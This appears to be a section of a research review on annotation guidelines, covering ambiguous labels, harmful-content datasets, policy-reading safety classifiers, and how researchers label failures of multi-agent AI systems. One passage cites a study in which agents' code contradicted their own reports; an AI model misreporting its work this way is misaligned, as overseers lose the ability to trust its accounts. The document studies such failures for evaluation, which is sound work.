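Even annotators who reach ordinary levels of agreement may not be applying the same rule. Ruggeri and colleagues had two pairs of annotators judge whether 200 sentences from news articles were subjective. One pair chose the label directly. The other pair recorded which of the guideline's 12 criteria applied to each sentence, and the researchers derived the label from those criteria.

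| Alpha | First 100 sentences | Second 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Pair who chose the label directly | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Pair who recorded criteria: resulting label | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Pair who recorded criteria: the criteria themselves | 0.29 | 0.39 |

The second pair often reached the same label through different criteria. Some of this is expected, since 12 criteria leave more room for disagreement than two labels. The pair who chose labels directly reported relying less on the guideline over time and consulting it mainly for difficult sentences. They may have absorbed its rules by then, but this can't be determined from their labels. Recording the criteria shows how annotators applied the rules, but it took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences instead of 60. The study had only two people per method, too few to estimate how often annotators choose the same label for different reasons.

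### Reporting the texts that remain ambiguous

Nakamura and colleagues recommend revising a guideline until clearer instructions no longer resolve disagreements. Projects may need to stop earlier, because an arbitrary rule can resolve almost any disagreement. A new rule is worth adding if what the researchers want to measure justifies it. For example, a study of public disorder has a reason to count a lone protester who blocks a road. If the study's purpose doesn't favour either answer, reporting the text as ambiguous is more honest.

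A majority vote can raise measured agreement without making the guideline clearer. When Nakamura and colleagues replaced individual coders' labels with the majority vote, the models' alpha rose by 0.08 on average, although the guideline and the models' answers were the same. They point out that the vote may simply have overruled a reasonable minority.

They propose reporting a range instead, which they call ambiguity-aware bounds. To find the share of texts in a category, they first count every ambiguous text as negative and then count every one as positive:

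lowest share = clear positives / all texts

highest share = (clear positives + ambiguous texts) / all texts

If 30 of 100 texts are clearly positive and 10 are ambiguous, the share of positive texts is between 30% and 40%. A majority vote that labelled six of the ambiguous texts positive would give 36%, without showing that 30% was equally defensible. The width of this range is the share of ambiguous texts, so narrowing it requires a justified new rule, not more texts of the same kind.

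Nobody can check every text in a large collection for ambiguity, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among several models as a rough indicator, then correct it with a random sample that people have reviewed. Suppose the indicator flags 12% of all texts as ambiguous. It also flags 12% of the sample, but the reviewers find only 10% ambiguous. Subtracting the two-point excess gives an estimate of 10% for the whole collection. The correction works like prediction-powered inference, except that the reviewers don't have to choose one label for an ambiguous text.

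#### Comparing two groups

Ambiguous texts cause more trouble when researchers compare groups. Suppose the 100 texts are speeches by large countries, and a second set of 100 speeches, by small countries, has 34 that are clearly positive and 10 that are ambiguous. Depending on how the ambiguous speeches are labelled, the positive share is 30% to 40% for large countries and 34% to 44% for small ones. The small countries' share could be from 6 points lower to 14 points higher, so researchers can't tell which group's share is larger.

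Nakamura and colleagues found this problem in the UN speeches, which come from *Who Securitizes?* (Arias, 2022). That study concluded that permanent members of the Security Council were more likely than other states to describe climate change as a security issue, and small island states less likely. Even with the revised guideline, Nakamura and colleagues judged 24 of 200 passages ambiguous. When they applied the bounds to all 4,525 passages, they found that choosing different defensible labels could reverse the direction of an estimated effect. Standard methods that assumed one right label per passage gave much more precise estimates, but did not account for this uncertainty.

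The ranges are deliberately cautious because they allow for the unlikely case that every ambiguous speech by a large country deserves one label and every ambiguous speech by a small country the other. Averaging over the coders' labels would give narrower ranges, but it would assume that an interpretation deserves more weight if more coders happened to choose it.

The ranges also depend on who decides what is ambiguous. For the UN speeches, all three coders marked passages they thought could have another label, but the one who had written the guideline made the final decision. Missing an ambiguous text makes the range too narrow, while marking too many only makes it wider than necessary. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise marking a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another reasonable label.

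#### Comparing two models

The same arithmetic applies to benchmark scores. Suppose that 90 of a benchmark's 100 texts are clear, and that one model labels 80 of those correctly while a second model labels 84 correctly. The first model could score from 80% to 90% on the whole benchmark and the second from 84% to 94%, depending on how someone labels the ten ambiguous texts.

The ranking can be certain even though the ranges overlap, because both models must be scored against the same labels for the ambiguous texts. If the models give different answers on only three of the ten ambiguous texts, only those three can change the gap between them, and the second model leads by one to seven points whichever labels are chosen. If they differed on five or more, the ranking could depend on labels that the guideline doesn't determine.

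## Labelling harmful content and failures of AI systems

Online platforms use classifiers to find abusive messages, and AI companies use them to catch dangerous requests and answers. Annotation guidelines for this work leave some cases undecided, as guidelines for labelling protests do, but here an arbitrary label can lead a platform to remove a harmless message or leave a threat up. Developers also rely on benchmark scores to decide whether a safety classifier is ready for use.

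### Three definitions of a harmful message

Datasets of harmful messages differ widely in what they count as harm. Here are three of them:

- Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, sorted about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, other offensive language, and neither. Hate speech must express hatred towards a group, or aim to demean, humiliate or insult its members.
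- Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, built the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) from 14,100 tweets. A tweet is offensive if it contains an insult, a threat or any profanity.
- Naseem, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2025), in *GameTox*, labelled almost 43,000 English chat messages from the online game World of Tanks. Their toxic categories are hate and harassment, threats, extremism, insults, and a fallback category for other messages that are offensive or spoil a player's reasonable enjoyment of the game.

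Suppose a player types "You're useless, give up" to a teammate. The message insults a person rather than a group, so it isn't hate speech under the first definition. It is offensive under OLID's definition and toxic under GameTox's, because both include personal insults. A classifier that labels it harmless is right on the first benchmark and wrong on the other two. Small changes to the message can change which of the three labels apply.

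| Message | Hate speech (Davidson and colleagues) | Offensive (OLID) | Toxic (GameTox) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're useless, give up" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Give up" | No | No | Yes |
| "Holy shit, great shot" | No | Yes | Unclear |

Naseem and colleagues list "Give up" as an example in their fallback category. A compliment that contains a swear word counts as offensive in OLID only because of that word. GameTox has no clear rule for such a compliment. Praise shouldn't spoil anyone's enjoyment, but the guideline lists "FFS", which is just swearing, as an offensive message.

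Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, similarly note that "you are awful at this" might count as toxic in an online game but not in a hate speech benchmark. In their experiments, accuracy on one set of comments about Fox News articles ranged from 61.6% with a definition of toxicity in games to 78.4% with a definition of hate speech on Twitter. The choice of model made a difference of only about five points on average.

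Researchers who reuse a dataset can also change its categories. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech classifiers, needed training data with two categories, so it merged the "offensive" and "neither" tweets from Davidson and colleagues into one category, "non-hateful". The offensive tweets made up 77.4% of the data, so most tweets in the new category would probably count as harmful under OLID's definition. A program that always answered "non-hateful" would be 94.2% accurate on the merged labels.

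### Conventions behind the labels

The written definitions explain only part of how annotators used these categories. Davidson and colleagues found that their crowdworkers tended to label racist and homophobic words as hate speech but sexist words as only offensive. Nothing in the definition would lead a newcomer to treat women differently from other groups. Some of these labels match what the researchers intended, since the paper gives sexist words in quoted rap lyrics as an example of offensive language that isn't hate speech. But the researchers also suspected social bias.

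A model can lose marks because of this convention. Casanova and colleagues' experiments used an expanded version of the definition, which adds a list of attributes including race, religion and gender. A model that follows this version should apply the label "hate speech" to a tweet that demeans women, but the gold label may well be "offensive".

Other labels were ordinary mistakes. The crowdworkers were told that an offensive word alone doesn't make a tweet hate speech. They still labelled one tweet as hate speech, apparently because it contained the name "Redskins", although the writer was objecting to that name as racist. Davidson and colleagues think the crowdworkers probably skimmed such tweets.

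Both problems affect the score of the team's classifier. Its overall F1 was 0.90, but on hate speech its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. A majority of coders chose "hate speech" for 5% of the tweets, and all of them did so for only 1.3%. So at least one coder had disagreed with the label on roughly three quarters of the tweets with a hate speech gold label. The team examined the hate speech tweets that the classifier had most confidently labelled "offensive" and thought that coders had perhaps mislabelled them.

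OLID's agreement figures depend heavily on who labelled the tweets and what they had to decide. In a trial with experts, Zampieri and colleagues measured a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 on whether tweets were offensive, but calculated it from only 21 tweets. Crowdworkers labelled the full dataset and also had to record whether an offensive tweet had a target and what kind. The first two workers agreed on all three questions for about 60% of tweets, and a third worker settled the rest.

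For GameTox, kappa rose from 0.78 in a pilot to 0.91 after the team revised the instructions and the five annotators discussed their disagreements. Better instructions may explain part of the rise, but the annotators had also learned one another's views. ChatGPT also suggested labels for the annotators to check. If they saw the same suggestions when the team measured agreement, some of that agreement came from ChatGPT.

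The GameTox guideline still has gaps. It defines extremism as extremist views, recruitment, or repeated sharing of political or religious beliefs, but its examples are the single words "nazis" and "muslim". A model that follows the examples might flag every mention of a religion, even though a single mention doesn't meet the definition. Other messages are too short to judge. A player who types "bot" may be insulting a teammate or pointing out a computer-controlled vehicle. Casanova and colleagues found that many of the errors models made with very low confidence were on fragments like this, whose meaning depends on the rest of the conversation.

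### Classifiers that read a written policy

A platform that changes its definition of harm usually has to retrain its classifier. A conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples but, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, not directly from the policy used to label them. It must infer the rules from what the harmful examples have in common.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that classify each message using a written policy the developer supplies with it. Each model returns its reasoning and a verdict. A games forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, find that the model misreads one of its rules, and reword the rule the same day. Anyone can download both models, which have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

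Labels still have some influence on models that read the policy. The models are an open version of a method that OpenAI developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by rewarding a model for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. In learning to reason from a policy this way, the model may also have picked up some of the experts' unwritten rules.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes three tests. In the first, an internal test, the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it gave the right verdict under every policy. The second used a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, and the third used ToxicChat, a public benchmark of people's messages to a chatbot. The table includes gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose model from which OpenAI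 developed the larger safeguard model.

| Model | Internal test, exact matches | 2022 moderation dataset, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The specialised training helped, since the safeguard models beat the general-purpose one on all three tests. The 46.3% is harder to interpret, because a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right on only 48% of messages. Label errors also accumulate. If 2% of the gold labels for each policy were wrong, again independently, a perfect model would match all ten on only 82% of messages.

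However, the report doesn't state how many policies there were, who wrote them, how the company produced the gold labels, or how often its experts agreed. Without this information, readers can't tell how much of the 53.7% failure rate came from the model.

The other two tests paired existing labels with policies that the original annotators may not have used. For the 2022 dataset, OpenAI gave the models its internal policies, adapting one policy to account for later changes. For ToxicChat, it wrote a short prompt based on some of its policies. If OpenAI's rules and ToxicChat's differ on a message, a model that follows its instructions perfectly will be marked wrong.

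In an independent comparison, *CourtGuard* (2026) gave the smaller model a set of safety policies from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Such comparisons are useful because the model's developers didn't choose the policy. But they have the same difficulty if the annotators who produced the gold labels followed different rules.

OpenAI also acknowledges, without giving figures, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. One likely reason these classifiers perform better is that they also learn the annotators' unwritten rules and some of their recognition skills, such as spotting a coded threat, from so many examples. Better prompts may not close the gap, because extra instructions corrected few of the initial errors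 in Casanova and colleagues' experiments.

The other limitation is the computing power that Safety Reasoner needs. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then examines only what they select. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches. In a system like this, the final error rate also depends on the labels used to train the small classifiers, because Safety Reasoner never examines messages they do not select.

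### Labelling what went wrong in an AI system

Researchers also label the behaviour of AI systems. In a multi-agent system, several AI agents share a task, and the record of their messages and actions can run to many pages. Suppose a planning agent passes on the wrong date and a booking agent buys a ticket without checking it. One annotator might reasonably blame the planner's mistake, while another might reasonably blame the missing check.

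The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is a guideline for labelling failures in systems made up of several AI agents. Cemri and colleagues published it in 2025, after six expert annotators studied seven such systems working on more than 200 tasks. Its 14 types of failure fall into three groups: poor specifications, breakdowns in coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

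Three annotators developed the definitions over several rounds. In each round, they labelled a few records separately, discussed their disagreements, and added, merged or reworded types of failure before labelling new records. Their average Cohen's kappa over 15 records was 0.88. Cemri and colleagues then gave the definitions and some examples to a language model, o1, to label records automatically. It matched 94% of the human labels, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most types of failure are absent from most records.

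The 0.88 agreement was between people who had helped write the definitions. Newcomers may agree less, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' study. Nobody appears to have tested whether outsiders with only the published definitions can reach the same agreement.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used MAST's definitions, examples and prompt unchanged, but replaced the automated annotator with gpt-5-mini. The share of conversations with coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0% after the agents were trained with a new method. The same annotator labelled both sets of conversations, so some of its errors probably cancel out in the comparison. The percentages are less certain, because the kappa of 0.77 was measured with a different model. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that three language models could assign different detailed causes to the same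 failure even when given the same definitions and material.

#### Tests of similar guidelines

*ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe behaviour by AI agents, comes closest to the missing test. Three graduate students with a background in agent safety received the complete definitions and rules of the benchmark's taxonomy and independently labelled 50 records. The table shows how often their labels matched the benchmark's final labels.

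| Annotator | Source of the risk | Type of failure | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 82% | 70% | 88% |
| Second | 86% | 60% | 80% |
| Third | 86% | 72% | 86% |

The students mostly recognised where the risk came from and what harm resulted, but on average they matched only about two thirds of the labels for the type of failure. The best model matched 16.5% of those labels across the benchmark, so ambiguity explains only part of its poor score. If outsiders applied MAST's definitions about as well, their agreement would fall well short of the original annotators'. But the two taxonomies differ, and the students' match with the final labels isn't the same measure as kappa.

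Agreement also depends on whether annotators check a proposed failure or have to find one themselves. *MASIF* (2026) reused 1,048 records from MAST to study its own category of failures, those that raise no visible error. In an audit of 45 records from its full collection, two people reviewed 73 failures that the benchmark had already marked, and both accepted 64 of them. They also found 21 that the benchmark had missed, but only five of these were found by both people independently. A benchmark whose annotators only confirm a model's suggestions can therefore show high agreement and still miss many failures.

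Discussion among annotators can also hide disagreement. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators identified the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it began. Before they discussed the cases, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then talked until everyone agreed, so the final labels don't show where they had differed.

In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators trained on practice cases and then labelled 536 failures separately. A fourth read the full records, along with the others' labels and evidence, and decided each final label.

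| Initial annotators who fully agreed with the final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Three | 35% |
| Two | 23% |
| One | 23% |
| None | 19% |

Full agreement was hard to reach because annotators had to match on every category that applied, the main category, and where the failure occurred. But the fourth annotator also removed 16 labels in one category that all three of the others had chosen. The fourth annotator had more evidence, so these removals may be right, but the final labels don't let us rule out that they reflect one person's reading of the guideline.

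Annotators agree more easily on some types of failure than others. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that experts could readily settle whether an agent's code contradicted its report but found it harder to judge whether an agent had thought deeply or adapted well, so the paper treats its findings on those failures as less certain. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.398 on "grounding", a category that covers failures such as stating a count without confirming it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps annotators' different explanations instead of choosing one, which makes sense when a failure has several causes.

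### What a safety classifier's error rate includes

A reported error rate for a safety classifier usually combines the model's mistakes with wrong labels and cases that the policy doesn't settle. Suppose a test set contains 100 messages with the gold label "harmful", and a classifier misses 12 of them. Reviewers then compare all 100 messages with the policy.

| Reviewers' finding | Messages | Missed by the classifier |
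|---|---|---|
| The message clearly breaks the policy | 82 | 4 |
| The policy doesn't settle the case | 15 | 5 |
| The message doesn't break the policy | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 12 |

The reported miss rate is 12%, but the classifier missed only 4 of the 82 clear violations, or 4.9%. If the company later decides that all 15 unsettled messages are harmful, the rate becomes 9 out of 97, or 9.3%. If it decides that all are acceptable, the rate stays at 4.9%, but the classifier now has ten false alarms. A company that requires a miss rate below 5% can't tell whether to approve the classifier until it writes a rule for these messages.

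The figure is even less stable for rare harms. GameTox contains 53 threats, so a test set with a tenth of its messages would have about five. If the label of one of them is undecided, the miss rate for threats could change by 20 percentage points.

A low error rate can also be misleading. Suppose a second classifier has learned the annotators' habits from labelled examples. It misses the same four clear violations, but matches the gold label on all 15 unsettled messages and on the three that don't break the policy. Its reported miss rate is 4%, a third of the first classifier's, but it finds no more of the clear violations and wrongly flags three acceptable messages.

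## How to audit an annotation guideline

In the safety classifier example, reviewers had to compare all 100 messages with the policy to find the 15 it didn't settle. Few teams could do that for a benchmark with thousands of items. Tai and Li propose using a language model to narrow the search. The model labels a sample using only the written guideline, and people then read a few of the documents where its labels differ from the gold labels. Tai and Li tried this audit on the BFRS guideline on political violence in Pakistan and on Hunter's credit-claiming guideline.

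### The five steps

The audit needs two separate sets of documents with gold labels. The auditor uses a development set to find and diagnose problems, and a held-out set only to test the revised guideline.

The auditor first has the model label the development sample using the original guideline, then calculates each category's precision, recall and F1. A category needs a closer look if its F1 is clearly the lowest, or if its gap between precision and recall is the largest and clearly not zero. High precision with low recall means the model uses the category too rarely, and the reverse means it uses the category too often. Tai and Li resample the documents with replacement thousands of times and recalculate the difference each time. They treat a difference as clear if the middle 95% of the results exclude zero.

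The auditor then uses the confusion matrix to see which wrong labels the model assigns, for example whether it labels most of the missed protests "riot" or "other".

In the third step, a human reviewer reads five documents for each major confusion, or up to ten if the cause is still unclear. The reviewer compares the text with the relevant guideline entries, the gold label and the model's answer, then attributes the mismatch to one of four causes.

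| Cause | Example from a protest guideline | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The guideline excludes strikes, but the model labels a picket line "protest" | Improve the model or the prompt |
| Gold-label problem | The guideline excludes strikes, but the gold label for a picket line is "protest" | Record the problem and recheck the labels |
| Guideline defect | The definition requires a political motive, but a clarification counts every march | Reword the clarification |
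| New substantive decision | No rule covers whether one person can hold a protest | Refer it to the experts responsible for the definition |

The auditor rewrites a guideline only when its wording is defective. Adding words to a rule that is already clear just makes the guideline longer, and writing a rule to match a wrong gold label would make the labelling error part of the guideline. A rule on lone protesters would change what the benchmark measures, which an auditor shouldn't do just to raise a score. Even when the wording is defective, the same fault must explain most of the documents reviewed to justify a change.

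*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) automates the rewriting but leaves out this attribution. Its models mark the names of diseases and other biomedical terms in research abstracts. The software finds the most frequent kind of mismatch with the gold labels in ten documents, has a model turn it into an if-then rule, and adds the rule to the guideline. It repeats this until the score stops improving. Kim and colleagues conclude that the method can improve guidelines but still has substantial room for improvement. The method suits their aim of reproducing a benchmark's existing conventions, but it treats every gold label as correct, so a few wrong labels in only ten documents could produce a new rule.

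In the fourth step of Tai and Li's audit, the auditor revises one entry at a time and records the old and new wording, the reason for the change and its expected effect. Finally, the model labels the held-out documents under each version of the guideline, with the same prompt and settings. The auditor can't use these results to make later changes, because the held-out data would then become a second development sample.

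A simple calculation gives the number of held-out documents needed. Suppose a revision corrects the model's answers on d of a category's n documents and spoils none. Recall rises by d/n, and the standard error of that rise is about √d/n, so the rise is √d standard errors. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, √d must be about 2.8, which makes d about 8. If the error affects a share p of the category's documents, then:

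documents needed ≈ 8 / p

Testing a revision that targets an error takes about 100 documents from the affected category if the error occurs in 8% of them, and about 400 if it occurs in 2%. These figures are minimums, because revisions usually also make some correct answers wrong.

### Unexplained killings in Pakistan

For the BFRS audit, Llama-3.3-70B labelled 573 development documents (about 50 per category) and 1,045 held-out documents (about 100 per category), with fewer where a category didn't have enough. The guideline was long, so software selected up to nine relevant entries for each document. These included the gold label's entry 96.9% of the time, so missing entries can't explain most of the errors.

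The fallback category, "other", had the lowest F1, at 0.404. The model matched the gold label on only 21 of the 50 "other" documents and labelled 15 of the rest "assassination". It also labelled 13 riots "other".

The entry for "other" covered incidents that were "not easily categorized", such as injuries from unexploded ordnance or violence from an unclear source. It also covered any event that didn't fit the other categories, but it listed only five of those categories, leaving out riot and terrorism. A literal reader could therefore conclude that a riot belonged in "other".

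The rules on assassination were inconsistent. The definition required deliberate targeting, but a clarification applied the label whenever "a body is found with bullet wounds or other marks of violence". If a report mentions only that police found an unidentified man shot dead beside a road, an annotator could choose "other" because the source of the violence is unclear, or "assassination" because the body has bullet wounds.

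Tai and Li classified both problems as guideline defects and rewrote the two entries.

| | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Other" | Use for events that are hard to categorise or don't fit elsewhere | Use only if the report gives too little information about the attacker and target, or the event is outside every specific category |
| A body with signs of violence | Label it "assassination" | Label it "assassination" if the report shows that someone singled out the victim; otherwise, if the death is unexplained, label it "other" |

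The new text also explains what counts as singling someone out, such as naming the victim, attacking them at home or at work, or stating a personal, family or political motive. The case of the man beside the road now belongs in "other".

The table shows F1 on the held-out documents as the two changes took effect.

| Category | Original guideline | "Other" revised | Both entries revised |
|---|---|---|---|
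| Other | 0.429 | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.771 |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.779 |
| Macro F1, all 12 categories | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.734 |

The model matched about 53 of the 100 gold labels for "other", up from 42. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in F1 runs from 0.031 to 0.185, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The rise for assassination could be due to chance.

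Tai and Li treat the improvement for riots as a side effect because they didn't edit the riot entry. But their new entry for "other" includes a note that a clash between groups is a riot even if it isn't political, so it's not surprising that the model labelled riots better.

The revision improved the boundary it targeted but didn't make the model noticeably better at the whole task. The gains in these three categories alone would have raised macro F1 by about 0.015, but it rose by only 0.003 because other categories got slightly worse. The largest loss was in government attacks on civilians, where recall fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

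It's also debatable whether the assassination rule needed a repair or a new decision about what counts as an assassination. In the original text, the sentence about bodies comes just after one about killings by suspected government agencies, so the writers may have meant to count such bodies as assassinations even if nobody had established a motive. The model's closer match with the gold labels suggests that the original coders often used the narrower rule, but only the writers could confirm what they meant.

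### A category with inconsistent labels

The screening also flagged government attacks on civilians, which had a precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.46. The model labelled about a quarter of these documents as attacks on armed groups. This is the category where near-identical reports of destroyed houses had opposite gold labels. Tai and Li attributed the confusion to the labels and did not change the entry, even though a rule that fitted the labels better might have raised the score.

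The labels may be less random than they look. Tai and Li print six of these reports. Three are labelled as attacks on civilians, and in those, police or security forces destroyed the buildings, with no mention of aircraft. In the three labelled as attacks on armed groups, helicopters or jets destroyed them. The original coders may have had an unwritten rule that demolishing a suspect's house counts as harming civilians, while bombing a hideout counts as combat.

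The results from Halterman and Keith's fine-tuned Mistral-7B make this more plausible. On the same development documents, it matched 70% of the gold labels for attacks on civilians, with a precision of 0.95, while Llama matched 46%. A model can't learn labels that differ at random, so these must follow some pattern. Six reports are too few to identify it, but an auditor could sort all the reports of destroyed buildings by method and check. If the rule exists, the experts should decide whether to adopt it, and leaving the entry alone would still have been right until they did.

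The fine-tuned model did much worse on the fallback category, "other", with an F1 of 0.232. Training on the labels hadn't taught it when to use that category. Llama, which had no training on these labels, reached 0.569 on the same documents with the revised guideline.

### The credit-claiming guideline and a second model

In the credit-claiming audit, Llama overused the fallback category, "descriptive". It gave that label to 70 development paragraphs, 29 of which had a different gold label. Tai and Li traced this to the conflicting instructions on what Europe "must" or "should" do. Under their revision, such a statement is descriptive only if it credits nobody in particular. Otherwise, it counts as credit claiming or credit sharing, depending on who gets the credit.

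On 321 held-out paragraphs, F1 for credit sharing rose from 0.589 to 0.653, and macro F1 from 0.651 to 0.679. F1 for "descriptive" fell slightly, from 0.623 to 0.605, because the model assigned that label less often and missed more of the paragraphs it applied to.

Tai and Li then repeated both audits with a second model, Gemma 4 31B. The diagnosis for BFRS was much the same. Gemma assigned "assassination" to nine documents whose gold label was "other", and all nine were among the 15 that Llama had mislabelled in the same way. The revisions written for Llama also raised Gemma's held-out F1, from 0.456 to 0.509 for "other" and from 0.760 to 0.840 for riots.

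For credit claiming, the revision did not improve Gemma's held-out scores. Gemma struggled mostly with leaders who shared the credit for an achievement, which it tended to label as credit claiming. Tai and Li therefore wrote another rule that the label is credit sharing if a leader credits both their own side and the EU or other countries for the same outcome, even if the leader emphasises their own contribution. The table shows how this rule changed F1 on the held-out paragraphs.

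| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Credit sharing | +0.044 | −0.029 |
| Credit claiming | +0.022 | −0.054 |
| Macro F1 | +0.018 | −0.035 |

The rule targeted an error that Llama didn't tend to make, and Llama applied the rule too broadly. Relying on the development sample would have led to the wrong decision about the rule for both models. On those 172 paragraphs, it raised Llama's macro F1 by 0.024 and lowered Gemma's by 0.030.

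The joint-credit rule also looks more like a new substantive decision than a repair. Hunter labels Macron's paragraph on European defence, which mixes shared and personal credit, as credit claiming, but under the new rule it would probably be credit sharing. Gemma's improvement doesn't show which label is right for research on how leaders take credit.

### What a higher score doesn't prove

A revised definition can raise F1 without being better, because F1 measures only how closely the model reproduces the existing gold labels. If the original coders shared a mistake, a revision that led the model to repeat it would raise the score. Tai and Li make this point themselves and leave final decisions about meaning to experts.

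No independent coders applied the revised text either. Outside coders had applied the original credit-claiming guideline inconsistently, and nobody knows whether the new wording would help them. A sentence that corrects one model's recurring error might be useless to people, who never made that error.

The audit can also miss gaps in the guideline, because it covers only items where the model's answer and the gold label differ. If a rule is missing but the two happen to agree, the audit won't find the gap. The reviewer also sees both answers before choosing a cause, which could make either seem more reasonable than it would on a fresh reading.

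### Complementary checks

#### Separating the model's errors from the task's

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many of a model's errors come from the task itself. The paper covers four educational tasks with ordered categories, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on a student's sentence. Two graduate students who hadn't produced the gold labels took a tutorial on the tasks, then received the same instructions as the models. Answers one level away from the gold label counted as boundary errors, and those further away counted as conceptual errors.

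For each type, the method divides the model's error rate, m, using the people's error rate, h:

errors due to the task = m × h / (h + m)

If the people make boundary errors on 20% of items and the model on 30%, the formula attributes 12 points of the model's errors to the task and 18 to the model. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the share due to the task changed by less than 1% on each of the four tasks, while the model's own errors fell. Different prompts barely changed the task's share either. Xu and colleagues conclude that better models and prompts can't remove ambiguity in the task.

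That conclusion is plausible, but the formula produces some of this stability by itself. If the model's error rate in the example fell from 30% to 20%, the task's share would fall only from 12 to 10 points, whatever the reason for the improvement. The method also doesn't measure whether people and models make mistakes on the same items, and it relies on the gold labels being right.

An auditor may find it useful to separate errors by type. Xu and colleagues suggest adding examples near the boundary if most errors are one level off (boundary errors), and rewriting the definition if most are further off (conceptual errors). Their results fit this advice, though four tasks are too few to establish a rule. Examples helped most on the task about teachers' replies, where people mainly made boundary errors, and helped little on a task about tutoring moves, where people mainly made conceptual errors.

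#### Recording the clause behind each label

An auditor can look for faulty clauses directly if annotators record which clause they used for each label. Ruggeri and colleagues found 115 sentences for which two annotators chose different criteria to judge whether the sentence was subjective. In 66 of these cases (57%), the annotators still assigned the same label, so comparing labels alone would have missed the disagreement.

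The same record shows when a right answer was given for the wrong reason. Ruggeri and colleagues trained a model to choose which kind of sexism, if any, a social media comment contained. Of the 970 sexist comments in the test, it recognised 788 as sexist but chose the wrong kind for 423 of them. An ordinary benchmark would count all 788 as correct. Pairs of clauses that people or models often confuse are good candidates for rewriting, though the study didn't test whether rewriting them helps. Recording clauses is slow, so it may be practical only for a sample.

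#### Ambiguous terms in a scientific vocabulary

Cases where a model's label differs from the existing one can also expose unclear definitions. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) studied records of bioassays, laboratory tests that measure a substance's effect on a biological system. They used the BioAssay Ontology, a standard vocabulary with definitions, as the guideline. Two databases had both labelled 236 of the assays, and their labels conflicted for 24.

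Seven models labelled 1,097 assays by format, such as "cell-based" or "organism-based". A senior curator reviewed 17 cases in which most models' labels differed from the existing one. The curator accepted the models' answer immediately in six cases, accepted it after seeing their evidence in another six, and considered it plausible in four more. One assay had "cell-based" in its title but tested a yeast. The curator first labelled it "cell-based", then noticed that the official definition counts single-celled organisms as organisms.

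The audit also found faults in the vocabulary. "Biosensor" had no definition, and the definitions of "simple measurement" and "visual observation" were ambiguous enough that the models and the curator applied them inconsistently. In a separate review of 11 records, the curator judged that six didn't contain enough information to determine how the assay detected its result, a problem that rewording the definitions wouldn't fix.

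Only one curator took part, and persuasive evidence can also support a wrong answer. For an assay on a malaria parasite, several models correctly noted that the parasite was a single-celled organism but still gave the wrong label, "cell-based". A stronger test would also show curators evidence for wrong labels and count how often they accepted it.

#### Unstated requirements in agent benchmarks

Some benchmarks test AI agents by giving them a task, such as analysing a data file, and running a script to check the result. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built BenchGuard, which uses language models to compare each task's instructions with its reference solution, evaluation script and software environment.

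One biology task was to find all genes whose activity differed significantly, but the reference solution first removed two samples, a step missing from the instructions. An agent that followed the instructions could get a different answer and be marked wrong. All five models detected the omission, though experts who had reviewed the benchmark had missed it. The missing rule is easier to find here than in most labelled benchmarks because the reference solution contains it as code, whereas gold labels show only the results of applying a rule.

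BenchGuard found 12 defects in the ScienceAgentBench benchmark, and the benchmark's creators confirmed them all. BIXBench provided a better test, because experts had already corrected 17 of 50 tasks there without BenchGuard's help. Their corrections addressed 24 problems, 21 of which were missing or ambiguous details in the instructions. BenchGuard's five models together identified 20 of the 24 problems exactly, while the best single model identified 13. The search cost less than $15.

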